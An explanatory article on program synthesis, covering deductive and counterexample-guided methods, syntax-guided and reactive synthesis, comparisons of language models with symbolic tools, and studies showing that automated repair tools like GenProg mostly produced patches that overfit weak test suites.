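# Growing software from goals: program synthesis, evolutionary search and the problem of checking the result

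## From written programs to searched ones

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program from a specification, which is a statement of what the program must do. A person states the goal and a machine searches through possible programs for one that meets it, whereas in ordinary programming the person works out the steps and writes them down. *Program Synthesis* (Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, 2017), a survey of the field, describes many ways of stating the goal: logical formulas, examples of inputs and outputs, demonstrations, plain language, and even half-finished programs.

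Any such search has four parts: a specification, a program space, a search procedure and an evaluator. The program space is the set of programs the search may consider, usually far smaller than everything a programming language can express. The search procedure picks which program in that space to try next, and a program it has proposed but that has not yet passed is called a candidate. The evaluator accepts, rejects or scores candidates. Gulwani and colleagues characterise a synthesiser by the first three parts and treat checking as part of the search technique. This section treats the evaluator separately because what it checks can differ from what the specification requires. For example, the specification may require a program that sorts every list, while the evaluator runs the candidate on twenty lists and compares the answers. A candidate that sorts all twenty correctly passes, but it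 may still fail on other lists.

### The larger of two numbers

To return the larger of two integers x and y, a programmer can write "if x ≤ y, return y; otherwise return x". That code contains a method (compare, then choose) but no statement of its purpose.

In a search, the user specifies what the program must do but not how. For a program f that returns the larger of two numbers x and y, the specification has three conditions: f(x, y) ≥ x, f(x, y) ≥ y, and f(x, y) equals either x or y. The review article *Search-based Program Synthesis* uses this task as its running example and begins with a program space that contains only sums built from x, y and constants, so every program has the form ax + by + c. The result must equal x whenever x is larger, which forces a = 1 and b = 0, but it must equal y whenever y is larger, which forces a = 0 and b = 1. No program in the space can meet both requirements,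 so no search procedure can succeed until the space is enlarged to allow expressions of the form "if test then this, else that".

The evaluator in this example is a solver that either proves a candidate correct for all integers or produces a counterexample, an input on which the candidate breaks the specification. The search procedure keeps every counterexample and proposes a short expression that is right on all of them. A run might go like this:

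| Candidate | Counterexample (x, y) | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x | (0, 1) | gives 0, should give 1 |
| y | (1, 0) | gives 0, should give 1 |
| 1 | (0, 0) | gives 1, should give 0 |
| x + y | (1, 1) | gives 2, should give 1 |
| if x ≤ y then y else x | none | |

The last line is the same program that the programmer wrote by hand. The machine had no instruction to compare the numbers. It arrived at the comparison because every shorter expression failed on at least one of the four counterexamples.

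A looser specification would have produced a different function. If the user asks only for a number greater than both inputs, many functions qualify, and the result depends on the program space and the search order.

### How fast program spaces grow

Five candidates were enough because the answer was tiny. The number of candidates grows very quickly as problems get larger. A Boolean function, for example, takes n yes-or-no inputs and returns a yes or a no. Its truth table has 2^n rows, one for each combination of inputs. Each row can independently hold either answer, so there are 2^(2^n) different functions. That makes 16 functions of two inputs, 256 of three, 65,536 of four, about 4.3 billion of five and about 18 billion billion of six.

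A user can give many examples and still leave many possible functions. Each row of the truth table that the user fills in halves the number that fit, so k rows leave 2^(2^n − k) functions of n inputs. With five inputs and 20 of the 32 rows filled in, 4,096 functions still match every example.

Each function can also be computed by infinitely many programs, and the number of possible programs grows exponentially with program length. Gulwani and colleagues gave an example in 2017 from superoptimisation, the search for a shorter or faster version of existing code. The best technique at the time could explore about 10^79 programs, but discovering an expert's implementation of MD5, a standard function for computing file fingerprints, would require exploring about 10^5943. Faster computers will not close that gap. A workable search has to narrow the space, rule out large groups of candidates at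 once, or have some guide to where the good programs are. With an unrestricted programming language and an arbitrary specification, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every instance.

### Compilers, code completion and verification

Like synthesisers, compilers turn a high-level description into a working program, and the makers of the first FORTRAN compiler advertised it as an "Automatic Coding System". Solar-Lezama (2018), in the MIT lecture notes *Introduction to Program Synthesis*, says the difference is search. A synthesiser has to discover how to do the task, while a compiler applies transformation rules on a schedule fixed in advance. Solar-Lezama admits that the line is blurry, since some research compilers search aggressively through possible transformations for the fastest result.

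Whether code completion counts as program synthesis depends on how the term is used. Solar-Lezama includes tools such as Copilot, which suggest the next lines as a programmer types, among today's forms of synthesis. But ordinary completion has no evaluator of its own. The tool offers a likely continuation, and the programmer decides whether to accept it. A system that connects the same model to a test suite, which rejects failures and prompts another attempt, has all four parts.

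A verifier takes an existing program P and checks whether S(x, P(x)) holds for every input x, where S(x, P(x)) means that P's output on x meets the specification. A synthesiser has to determine whether any P satisfies this condition and, if so, produce one. It can use a verifier to evaluate candidate programs, as in the table above.

### From Church's problem to Software 2.0

The ambition to automate programming is as old as the computer. In 1945 Alan Turing wrote that programming need never become drudgery, because any quite mechanical part of it "may be turned over to the machine itself". Solar-Lezama quotes this remark at the start of the course.

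The logician Alonzo Church gave the problem a mathematical form in 1957. The task is to find a circuit that satisfies a requirement written in a suitable logic, or to determine that no such circuit exists. In the version that later researchers settled on, the circuit reads an endless stream of bits and must output one bit at each moment, relying only on what it has read so far. No circuit can therefore satisfy the requirement "output now the bit that will arrive next", even though every input stream has an output stream that satisfies it.

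Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved this version in 1969 for specifications in monadic second-order logic, whose formulas can refer to sets of moments in time. As Drucker and Rabinovich (2025) describe in *Synthesis of Infinite State Systems*, the solution converts the formula into a finite automaton and the automaton into an infinite game, in which one player chooses the inputs and the other the outputs. An algorithm then determines which player can always win. If it is the output player, the winning strategy is the circuit. Church's own wording did not confine the problem to finite-state machines; the field narrowed it afterwards. *History-Deterministic Parity Automata* (2025) uses the problem's other current name, reactive synthesis.

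Researchers in artificial intelligence pursued the same goal through theorem proving. *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving* (Green, 1969) described QA3, a program that proved statements of the form "there exists an x such that..." and kept track of which x the proof had constructed. In one example, an object stands at point b, and a robot can push it from b to c and from c to d. QA3 proves that a state exists in which the object is at d, and the proof contains the plan to push it from b to c, then from c to d.

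A proof that a solution exists does not always yield a usable program, though, as Green found. Suppose action i takes a machine from state a to either b or c, but nobody knows which. Action j leads from b to the goal, and k leads there from c. The theorem prover correctly concludes that the machine can reach the goal, but its answer, "i then j, or i then k", is useless to the machine because it doesn't specify which action to take after i. Green solved this by adding a test to the language, so that the proof could produce "do i; if at b do j, otherwise do k".

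Loops were harder, because they correspond to mathematical induction, which the theorem provers of 1969 handled badly. *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis* (Manna and Waldinger, 1978) describes a system of rules that combined induction with the older methods. One example specifies the integer square root of n as an integer z such that z² ≤ n < (z + 1)². This defines the answer completely without indicating how to compute it. To get a program, one proves that such a z exists for every non-negative integer n, using a proof constructive enough to show how to find z, and then extracts the program from the proof. The same proof also shows that the program is correct, as *Deductive Synthesis of the Unification Algorithm* (Manna and Waldinger, 1981) stresses for a larger case. The system had not been implemented in 1978. Gulwani and colleagues also report that a complete formal specification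 often proved as complicated as the program itself, which pushed researchers towards using examples to state goals.

Andrej Karpathy's 2017 essay *Software 2.0* extended the idea of program search to neural networks. In what Karpathy calls Software 1.0, a programmer specifies one point in program space by writing each line. In Software 2.0, people collect a dataset of desired behaviour, choose a network architecture, and use gradient descent to find a setting of the network's numbers that works. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts these numbers slightly in whatever direction reduces the network's error. In the four-part scheme, the dataset is the specification, the architecture defines the program space, gradient descent is the search procedure, and the measured error is the evaluator.

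The program in the table above is a line of source code that a reader can follow and argue about. Training instead produces weights, often millions of numbers or more, which determine everything the network computes, though no single one of them is "the comparison". A programmer who finds a bug edits the code, while the team behind a network adds more examples of the hard case and trains again. The essay is enthusiastic about the new method but acknowledges that in many applications people will choose between a 90% accurate model they understand and a 99% accurate one they don't.

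Karpathy restated the thesis in November 2025, in a passage that the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) reproduces. He argued that verifiability is now the best predictor of which tasks the new kind of software can do, because machines can optimise directly for whatever they can check. The task's environment has to be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that many attempts are practical; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each one. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* quotes the short version, that Software 1.0 automates what people can specify and Software 2.0 automates "what you can verify".

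"Verify" sets a low bar here, since a game score or a handful of tests is enough. The claim is about which tasks a search can make progress on, and it leaves open whether the evaluator measures the right thing. O'Reilly also warns that building the check may be harder than training the model, and gives the example of an AI-written biography of the software developer Tim Bray, with many subtle errors that only Bray would notice.

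### Testing, proof and Rice's theorem

Testing runs a program on some inputs and compares the results with what they should be. A proof shows that a statement holds for every input it covers. For example, the candidate x + y gives the right answer on (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0), so a tester who stopped at those three cases would have accepted it.

More tests help, but exhaustive testing is rarely practical. Two 32-bit integers have 2^64 possible pairs of values, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. A two-line proof covers every pair. If x ≤ y, the program returns y, which is at least x, at least y, and one of the two. Otherwise x > y, and the program returns x, which meets the same three conditions.

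A proof establishes only what its statement covers. For example, the formula (x + y)/2 correctly averages two numbers in ordinary arithmetic, but *Search-based Program Synthesis* points out that it is wrong on a machine with 32-bit numbers, because the sum can overflow before the division happens. A proof that the formula is correct for mathematical integers is valid, but it does not establish what the machine will do.

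No tool can take any program and any specification and always determine whether the program meets the specification. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. If a property concerns what programs compute rather than how their text looks, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide correctly and in finite time, for every program, whether the program has that property.

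"Returns the larger of its two inputs" is such a property. Suppose a procedure could decide whether any given program has it. For any program M and input w, we could build a new program that runs M on w, discards the result, and then returns the larger of its own inputs, x and y. This new program has the property exactly when M stops on w, because it never returns anything if M runs forever. The procedure could therefore be used to decide whether any program stops on any input, which is the halting problem, and Turing's work of 1936 rules that out.

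The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but people can still prove a particular program correct, as the two-line argument above did. The theorem also does not apply to every restricted program space. For programs built only from integer addition, comparison and if-then-else, a decision procedure exists for specifications written in the same terms, which is why the evaluator in the worked example could always return an answer. A checker for a richer language can stay sound by sometimes returning "don't know".

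Synthesis has an advantage over verification here because a search can reject any candidate whose correctness it fails to establish and try another, whereas a verifier has to deal with whatever program it is given. The search discards some correct programs this way.

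## Synthesis from a formal specification

When the specification is a logical formula, the synthesis problem fits on one line:

∃P ∀x φ(x, P(x))

In words, there is a program P such that, for every input x, the relation φ holds between x and P's output. In the larger-of-two-numbers task, x is the pair of integers and φ is the three conditions on the output.

Synthesis from a formal specification is difficult because the machine has to find one program that meets the specification for every input. It can prove that a suitable output always exists, or it can guess a program from a handful of inputs and then check it against the specification.

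### Programs extracted from proofs

Deductive synthesis, the theorem-proving approach of Green's QA3, finds a program by proving this formula. Le Goues (2020) explains in *Lecture Notes* that in constructive logic, a proof that something exists has to produce an example of it, so a proof of the formula has to produce a program.

Manna and Waldinger's 1978 system keeps the proof in a table with columns for assertions (facts already known), goals and output. The output column records the piece of program that each step has built and does not affect the proof. The proof ends when a goal reduces to "true" and the output entry beside it uses only operations that the programming language offers.

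To find the larger of two integers x and y, the goal is a z such that z ≥ x, z ≥ y, and either z = x or z = y. The "either... or" splits the goal into two rows. If z = x, only x ≥ y remains to be proved, and the output column contains "x". If z = y, only y ≥ x remains, and the output column contains "y". At least one of these conditions always holds, so a further rule joins the rows into the goal "true", with the output "if x < y then y else x", and the method reaches this program without trying any wrong candidates.

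Recursive programs come from proofs by induction. Such a proof may assume that the theorem holds for smaller inputs, and wherever it uses that assumption, the extracted program calls itself on the smaller input. "Smaller" must be defined so that no sequence of inputs can keep getting smaller forever, which also guarantees that the program stops.

People have to supply a complete specification and enough axioms about the lists, numbers or other data the program handles. A person or a program also has to choose which rule to apply next. The 1978 paper leaves aside this choice, which is itself a search problem.

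### Counterexample-guided synthesis

*Program sketching*, by Solar-Lezama (2012), describes Sketch, a system that completes partial programs by guessing and checking. The programmer marks the unknown parts with "??". In the simplest example, the program computes y = x * ??, an assertion requires y to equal x + x, and Sketch fills in 2.

A more useful example isolates the lowest 0 in a string of bits, so that 01010011 becomes 00000100. A programmer may remember that the fast method adds a constant, negates something and combines two words with a bitwise "and", but forget the details. The sketch is ~(x + ??) & (x + ??). A slow loop that inspects one bit at a time serves as the specification. In less than a second, Sketch finds ~(x + 0) & (x + 1).

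The procedure is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, usually shortened to CEGIS:

1. Start with one random input.
2. Find values for the unknowns that make the program correct on every input collected so far. If there are none, the sketch has no solution.
3. Search for an input on which this candidate fails. If there is none, return the candidate.
4. Otherwise add this counterexample to the collection and go back to step 2.

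The loop replaces one hard question with many easier ones. Step 2 looks for a program that works on a few known inputs, and step 3 looks for an input that breaks one known program. Solar-Lezama compared the loop with general solvers for Boolean formulas that contain both "there is" and "for every". The winner of the 2006 competition for such solvers took 94 seconds on a problem that Sketch solved in 0.1 seconds, and it failed on three harder problems that Sketch solved.

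The run that synthesized a program to find the larger of two numbers followed this loop. Four counterexamples ruled out the candidates x, y, 1 and x + y before the conditional program passed. The run tried the constant 1 because that is the right answer on the first two counterexamples, (0, 1) and (1, 0).

*Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (Alur, Bodik and colleagues, 2013), the source of this run, reports that the search generated about 200 expressions and stored only about 80. If two expressions agree on every input collected so far, the search needs only one of them as a building block. After the first counterexample, for instance, y and 1 look identical because both give 1 on (0, 1). The next counterexample separates them, and because any new counterexample can do this, the enumeration restarts each time one arrives.

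Alur and colleagues also carried out step 2 with a constraint solver instead of enumeration. The solver produced x, then "if x ≤ x then y else x" (a roundabout way of writing y), and then a correct conditional. Their third method changes a random part of the current candidate. The method always accepts a new candidate that fails no more examples than the old one, and it sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. With the default setting, it accepts a candidate that fails one more example about 61% of the time.

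CEGIS is fast only if a few inputs are enough to determine the answer. Solar-Lezama calls this the bounded observation hypothesis and treats it as an empirical claim. In the benchmarks, the number of rounds grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of distinct candidates, as expected if each counterexample removes a fraction of those remaining. The hypothesis fails for a program that adds two 4-bit numbers by looking up the answer in a table. Each input tests only one table entry, so the loop has to go through all the inputs.

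A larger case was AES, a standard encryption algorithm. A fast implementation relies on precomputed tables, and Sketch filled in 32,768 bits of them in 655 rounds, which took about an hour. The resulting code was within 10% of the speed of the hand-optimised version in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, and more than 900 times faster than the plain version that served as the specification.

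### Grammars and superoptimisation

By 2013 several research groups had tools that combined a logical specification with a restricted program space, each in its own format. Alur and colleagues defined the common problem, syntax-guided synthesis, usually written SyGuS. The user supplies a formula φ and a grammar that generates the permitted expressions. A background theory, such as integer arithmetic with addition and comparison, fixes what the symbols mean. The task is to find an expression from the grammar that makes φ true for all inputs when it replaces the unknown function. This grammar, slightly abridged from theirs, permits conditionals but no addition:

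```
Term := x | y | constant | if Cond then Term else Term
Cond := Term ≤ Term | Cond and Cond | not Cond
```

A grammar can also express requirements that φ cannot, such as a limit of seven multiplications in a program that multiplies two-by-two matrices. A program with eight multiplications gives the same output, so the limit is a requirement on the program's text.

The choice of grammar affects how much computation synthesis takes. For a set of bit-manipulation problems, Alur and colleagues wrote narrow grammars, containing only the operations the answer needed, and broad ones, where the solver had to work out which operations to use. The choice affected every solver on at least some problems. But a narrow grammar requires the user to know part of the answer. Polgreen (2019), in *Synthesis without Syntactic Templates*, points out that any constant the solution needs must already be in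 the template, and investigates how to synthesize programs without a template.

Superoptimisation, which looks for a shorter or faster version of an existing program Q, uses Q as the specification, so φ(x, P(x)) becomes P(x) = Q(x). Any correct program, however slow, can therefore take the place of a logical formula. The random search described above adapts a superoptimiser that Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken published in 2013. Their task was easier in one respect, because the original program is already a solution and its length sets an upper limit on how far to search. CryptOpt, a later system for cryptographic code, combines this kind of random search with a proof that the new code is equivalent to the old.

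### Systems that never stop

A controller for a lift or a network switch reads inputs and responds for as long as it runs, without producing a final output. Church's problem concerns systems of this kind. Their specifications now usually use linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary logic, including G ("always") and F ("eventually").

A standard example is an arbiter, which shares one resource between two processes. Process 1 sends a request r1 and waits for a grant g1, and process 2 does the same with r2 and g2. The specification has three parts:

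- G ¬(g1 ∧ g2): the arbiter never grants both at once.
- G (r1 → F g1): every request from process 1 eventually gets a grant.
- G (r2 → F g2): the same for process 2.

"For every input" now means every infinite sequence of requests. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) presents two machines that satisfy this specification. One gives priority to process 1, and the other alternates its grants regardless of the requests, which may not be what the user intended.

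Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1989 that synthesis from LTL takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. The running time can grow roughly like 2^(2^n) for a formula of length n, so one more symbol can square it. The classical algorithm first turns the formula into an automaton that may be exponentially larger. It then makes the automaton deterministic, so that its state depends only on what has happened so far, and this step can add a second exponential.

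No algorithm can avoid doubly exponential time in general. *Generalised Rabin(1) synthesis* (2010) explains that for some specifications, even the smallest correct implementation is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, so just writing it down takes that long. This argument does not depend on any unproven assumption about complexity. The same paper cites evidence that such specifications are rare in practice.

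Users can also accept a less expressive logic such as GR(1), which roughly covers requirements of the form "if the environment keeps doing what is assumed, the system keeps doing what is required". According to *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis* (2024), this reduces the complexity of synthesis to a single exponential in the number of basic propositions, and to a polynomial when that number is fixed.

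### The guarantee, and why the programs stayed small

A program that passes the verifier satisfies φ on every input the verifier covered. Sketch's verifier covered every possible machine word for bit-manipulation problems, but only the integers from 0 to 8 for most integer problems. In one test, Sketch rediscovered the Karatsuba method for multiplying large numbers, but it checked the result only on four-digit numbers, with each digit limited to two bits. The programs validated on such small ranges were correct in general, but Solar-Lezama could establish this only by examining them by hand. The guarantee also doesn't cover anything φ leaves out, such as memory use.

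The programs were short. The largest of Sketch's hard bit-manipulation problems was a 47-line sketch. Alur and colleagues tested three solvers, and none could synthesise a loop-free function to search a sorted list of more than four elements, while Sketch could do so for seven elements.

In Alur and colleagues' benchmarks, checking a candidate was easy, and the only difficulty was the size of the program space. In the AES case, however, checking took about 66 of the 79 minutes of solver time. Longer programs also need longer specifications, which people have to write. The thesis *Reactive Synthesis* (2018) gives this as the major reason why reactive synthesis is less widespread than model checking, the automatic verification of existing designs.

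### Language models against symbolic tools

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on text and code. It can propose or edit programs without having to enumerate a program space, but its proposals aren't guaranteed to be correct. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) compares two LLMs with symbolic tools, which search by logical rules, on four kinds of formal specification, and uses a verifier to check the LLMs' answers.

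OpenAI's GPT-5 had one attempt at each task, at a medium reasoning setting. Qwen, a smaller open model with 32 billion parameters, could try repeatedly until time ran out. The limit was 10 minutes per task, or 15 for recursive functions. Neither model received counterexamples.

| Task | Number of tasks | Symbolic tool | GPT-5 | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State machines from LTL | 433 | 396 (ltlsynt) | 229 | 50 |
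| Syntax-guided synthesis | 148 | 137 (cvc5) | 143 | 96 |
| Gaps in distributed protocols | 171 | 140 (PolySemist) | 136 | 102 |
| Recursive functions | 42 | 41 (Cataclyst) | 41 | 39 |

The symbolic tool had a large lead only on LTL. GPT-5 won narrowly on syntax-guided synthesis. It also overtook PolySemist, solving 149 tasks, when Egolf and colleagues dropped the requirement to follow the protocol grammar. The symbolic tools were faster than GPT-5 in all four domains, despite running on much weaker hardware. On LTL, ltlsynt averaged 4.6 seconds per solved task and GPT-5 averaged 107 seconds.

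Some of GPT-5's LTL failures had little to do with logic. It ran out of its token budget on 72 tasks and made syntax errors on 51. It solved only 150 tasks when it had to write circuits in a low-level format, compared with 229 in a more readable one. Qwen wasted many attempts by repeating itself. Only 165 of its 1,159 responses on the recursive functions were distinct.

*Natural Synthesis* (2026) reversed the LTL result two months later. It used all 1,586 specifications from the 2025 reactive synthesis competition, including those that no system can satisfy. For these, the models had to produce a strategy for the environment that makes every possible system violate the specification. The models wrote Verilog, a standard language for hardware design, and a model checker returned a counterexample whenever an answer failed.

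| System | First attempt | After one counterexample round | After two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,392 | 1,449 | 1,467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,193 | 1,311 | 1,355 |
| ltlsynt | 1,297 | – | – |

*Natural Synthesis* attributes the different outcome to the unsatisfiable specifications, Verilog, counterexamples and larger reasoning budgets. The model was also newer. Counterexamples cannot be the main cause for GPT-5.5, because it beat ltlsynt on its first attempt. Reasoning mattered a great deal, since GPT-5.5 solved only 123 tasks with it switched off. The paper also makes the improvement look larger than it was by listing GPT-5's earlier score as 229 out of 1,586, when Egolf and colleagues had posed only 433 of those tasks.

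An accepted answer is as trustworthy here as one from a symbolic tool, since the model checker has proved that it meets the specification. If the model finds no answer, a solution may still exist, whereas ltlsynt can determine whether there is one for any LTL specification, given enough time and memory.

The models also tried to produce designs that work for any number of clients, a problem that no algorithm can solve in general. GPT-5.5 solved about 36 of 57 on average. The checker could test these designs only with particular numbers of clients, so they are not guaranteed to work with others.

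LLMs also did well on small pieces of Java. In *LLM-based Program Synthesis in Correctness-by-Construction Engineering*, Kodetzki, Grimm and colleagues gave four models 57 specifications, each stating what must hold before and after a piece of code runs. All four beat an existing method built on cvc5, and the best, Claude, was correct on 80.70%. The cvc5 method was a weak baseline because it supports only basic assignments and mathematical expressions.

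### Giving the counterexample to the model

Many systems that generate programs with LLMs give the LLM only a score as feedback, such as the number of tests passed. Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026), in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, tested whether a counterexample works better. Their programs were heuristics for planning puzzles, which are functions that estimate how far a state is from the goal. A simple planner can use hill climbing, which always moves to a neighbouring state with a lower estimate, but it gets stuck if there is no such state.

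Pereira and colleagues wanted heuristics on which hill climbing never gets stuck. A checker followed the paths of decreasing heuristic value on a set of training puzzles. When it found a state from which no move lowered the value, it stopped and sent the model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) that state, its value and the values of all the states reachable in one move.

In a block-stacking puzzle, for example, the model's first heuristic scored one state 4 and the states after both useful next moves 5. Two blocks were in each other's way, but the function added a penalty for this only after the arm had picked one up. The final version detects the conflict at the start, so the first state scores 6 and both moves lead to states that score 5.

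The repair loop needed an average of 3.4 programs per run, compared with 25 for the best earlier method, which generates candidates independently and keeps the best scorer. The loop's heuristics solved 623 of 900 larger test puzzles by hill climbing alone, while the earlier method's solved 573 with a more thorough search that can backtrack. When Pereira and colleagues replaced the loop's property check with numerical feedback, its heuristics solved 573 with the thorough search and 412 by hill climbing, so repeated attempts alone do not explain the gain.

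There is no proof that the property holds for these heuristics on new puzzles. The checker examined only the training set, and it passed a heuristic on a puzzle if it found no counterexample within 30 seconds. In practice, the property carried over well. Hill climbing got stuck in one of 2,700 test runs, and every other run either found a plan or reached its time limit.

Other papers report mixed results from giving LLMs counterexamples. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) found that counterexamples from a verifier substantially improved LLMs' synthesis of regular expressions (patterns that describe sets of strings), especially when the counterexamples were clustered. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026) used LLMs to propose loop invariants, statements that stay true on every pass through a loop and help to prove a program correct. Adding counterexamples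 to the prompt did not help and often made results worse, particularly for smaller models. The prompt already contained a compact list of disproved invariants, and according to the paper, the counterexamples made it longer without adding anything the model could use.

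## Synthesis from examples and tests, and what they leave undecided

Few people can write a logical formula for what they want, but most can give an example or two. In programming by example, the specification is a list of inputs with the right output for each. A test suite is much the same kind of specification. Both cover only the listed inputs, so a program can meet the whole specification and still do anything on all other inputs.

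### FlashFill

Excel's Flash Fill, introduced in the 2013 version, fills in the rest of a column after the user types the wanted output beside a row or two. Gulwani, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues present it as the first mass-market product of this kind. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) describes the method behind it.

The programs cut pieces out of the input, add constant text and join the results, with loops and conditions where necessary. Suppose the user wants to turn (425)-706-7709 into 425-706-7709. One program copies the three numbers and prints hyphens between them. Another copies "425" and then "-706-7709" as a single piece. A third ignores the input and prints 425-706-7709 on every row.

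There are far too many such programs to list, so the algorithm stores them all in one graph. It puts a node at each position in the output, which makes 13 nodes for twelve characters, and draws an edge from each node to every later one, 78 in total. Each edge represents the piece of output between its two nodes, and its label holds every way of producing that piece. A path from the first node to the last, with one option chosen from each label, is a program. Twelve characters can be cut into pieces in 2^11 = 2,048 ways, and the 78 edges cover all of them. The labels also save space by storing the descriptions of where a substring starts and ends separately, so 20 of each represent 400 ways to extract it.

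The algorithm builds another graph for a second example and keeps only the programs that appear in both graphs. If the graphs have no program in common, it treats the examples as separate cases and looks for a condition that distinguishes them, such as whether the input contains a slash.

Many programs usually survive. Gulwani lists several ways to extract 706 from 425-706-7709, including these:

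- the second number
- the second-to-last run of letters or digits
- everything between the first hyphen and the last

On the input 425-706-7709-12, they return 706, 7709 and 706-7709.

All three fit the user's example, so the example gives no reason to pick one. Gulwani designed a ranking by hand to make the choice. Programs rank higher for having fewer pieces, using broad classes of character instead of narrow ones, and copying from the input instead of printing a constant. Because of that last rule, the program copies the 425 in the first example, and a number in the 510 area keeps its own code. With the opposite rule, every number in the column would get the code 425. Gulwani admits that "some of these choices are subjective" but reports that they work well. On more than 100 problems, mainly from help forums and Excel's product team, no user needed more than four rounds of examples.

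In one success story, a colleague had a list of web links with page hits and wanted to keep the hits only for links in the "pictures" directory. From a few examples, the tool produced the right column. Its language had no way to refer to the word "pictures", so the program it found tested whether a link contained at least six slashes. This happened to be true of every pictures link on the list and no others. A link such as /um/people/sumitg/pictures/index.html has five slashes, so the program would have given it zero hits.

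### Twenty rows of a truth table

A program overfits to tests when it passes them but behaves wrongly on other inputs. The earlier example of a Boolean function with five inputs leaves much room for overfitting, because 2^12 = 4,096 functions pass any set of tests that covers only 20 of the 32 rows in its truth table.

On any one of the 12 untested rows, 2,048 of these functions return yes and 2,048 return no. The tests therefore give no information about that row, and testing more of the other rows would not change this. Exactly one function is right on all 12 rows, and 12 more have a single error. On average, the 4,096 functions get six of the 12 rows wrong.

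The same 20 tests can be enough if the program space is smaller. Suppose it contains only the 64 functions that pick some of the five inputs and check whether the number of yeses among them is odd, or whether it is even. Any two of these functions disagree on at least 16 of the 32 rows, so they can't agree on all 20 tests, and at most one of them passes. At least 4,095 functions outside this space also pass the tests, and only the restriction excludes them. If the wanted function is not among the 64, the search can't find it.

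### Why drawing more candidates does not help

Suppose each candidate a search draws has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being correct and a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong but passing the tests. A million draws will produce about 100 correct programs and 1,000 wrong ones that pass, so about 9% of the passing programs are correct. Ten million draws will produce about ten times as many of each, so the share will still be about 9%.

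Drawing more programs makes it more likely that at least one passes, since about one in 909 does, but it doesn't make a passing program more likely to be correct. That likelihood depends on the ratio of correct to wrong programs among those that pass. If an extra test catches nine in ten of the wrong programs and none of the correct ones, the million draws leave 100 of each, and the share of passing programs that are correct rises to 50%.

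In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) analysed 1,104 search spaces of SPR and Prophet, two tools that try changes to a faulty program until one passes its tests. A search space typically contained at most one correct patch for a given defect, while wrong patches that passed the tests were typically orders of magnitude more abundant. Richer spaces contained correct patches for more defects, but sometimes led the tools to find fewer correct patches.

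### GenProg's 55 repairs

Automated program repair starts from a program that fails at least one test and searches for a change that makes it pass every test. GenProg, the best-known early system, used evolutionary search, which keeps a population of candidates, alters the better ones and repeats. Each candidate was a list of edits, which could delete a statement or use code from elsewhere in the same program to replace a statement or insert a new one. A candidate's score was the number of tests it passed, with those the original program had failed counting double.

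*A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) reported that GenProg repaired 55 of 105 defects in eight open-source C programs, which together had 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests. A successful repair cost $7.32 on average.

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the patches generated by GenProg. They called a patch plausible if it produced the right output on every input in the test suite, and correct if it eliminated the defect. Of GenProg's 414 patches, 110 were plausible and 5 were correct. They found similar results for two related systems, RSRepair and AE.

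| System | Defects attempted | Reported repaired | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | – | 27 | 3 |

Faulty checking caused the drop from 55 to 18. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only whether the program exited normally, not what it output. The PHP tests ran on the patched PHP interpreter, so a patch could interfere with its own evaluation.

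The drop from 18 to 2 comes from overfitting to the tests. Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion, such as removing a statement or returning early from a function. Often the only test that used a feature was the one that exposed its fault, so a patch could pass the test suite by removing the feature. In libtiff, a check against integer overflow fired when it shouldn't have. The patches removed the check, which brought back an old vulnerability that let a remote attacker run code on the machine.

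Qi and colleagues built Kali, the last system in the table, to test this explanation. Kali can only remove functionality, by forcing a condition to be always true or always false, inserting a return, or deleting a statement. It did at least as well as the other three systems, so GenProg's more elaborate search had gained nothing measurable on these defects.

Qi and colleagues also reran GenProg with repaired test scripts and extra tests that exposed the wrong patches. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all wrong. After they added a test to rule out each of these, GenProg produced no more patches. It may have failed because its program space contained few correct patches, or because most of the defects had only one failing test. The unpatched program already passed all the other tests, so a candidate that was halfway to a repair got the same score as one that had made no progress.

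### Student programs and held-out tests

Qi and colleagues judged correctness by examining each patch. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, also from 2015, Smith, Barr and colleagues used a second test suite that the repair tool never saw. They collected 998 faulty versions of six small programs assigned in an introductory C course. Each assignment had two test suites. The instructor wrote one from the requirements, and a tool named KLEE generated most of the other to exercise every branch of a reference solution.

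Smith and colleagues gave GenProg and TrpAutoRepair (another name for RSRepair) 778 of the programs that failed at least one of the instructor's tests. They ran each tool on every program with four sizes of test suite and 20 random seeds, for a total of 62,240 attempts per tool. GenProg found a patch that passed all the tests it was given in 25.9% of attempts, and TrpAutoRepair did so in 31.1%. When the tools were given the instructor's full suite, the median patch from either tool passed only 75% of the held-out tests.

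Test suites with higher coverage led to better patches. The tools did the most harm to programs that already passed most of their tests, where a patch was more likely to break held-out tests than to fix them. The source of the tests also mattered. Patches built on the KLEE tests did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches built on the instructor's tests did on the KLEE tests, even though the KLEE suite covered every branch of the reference solution.

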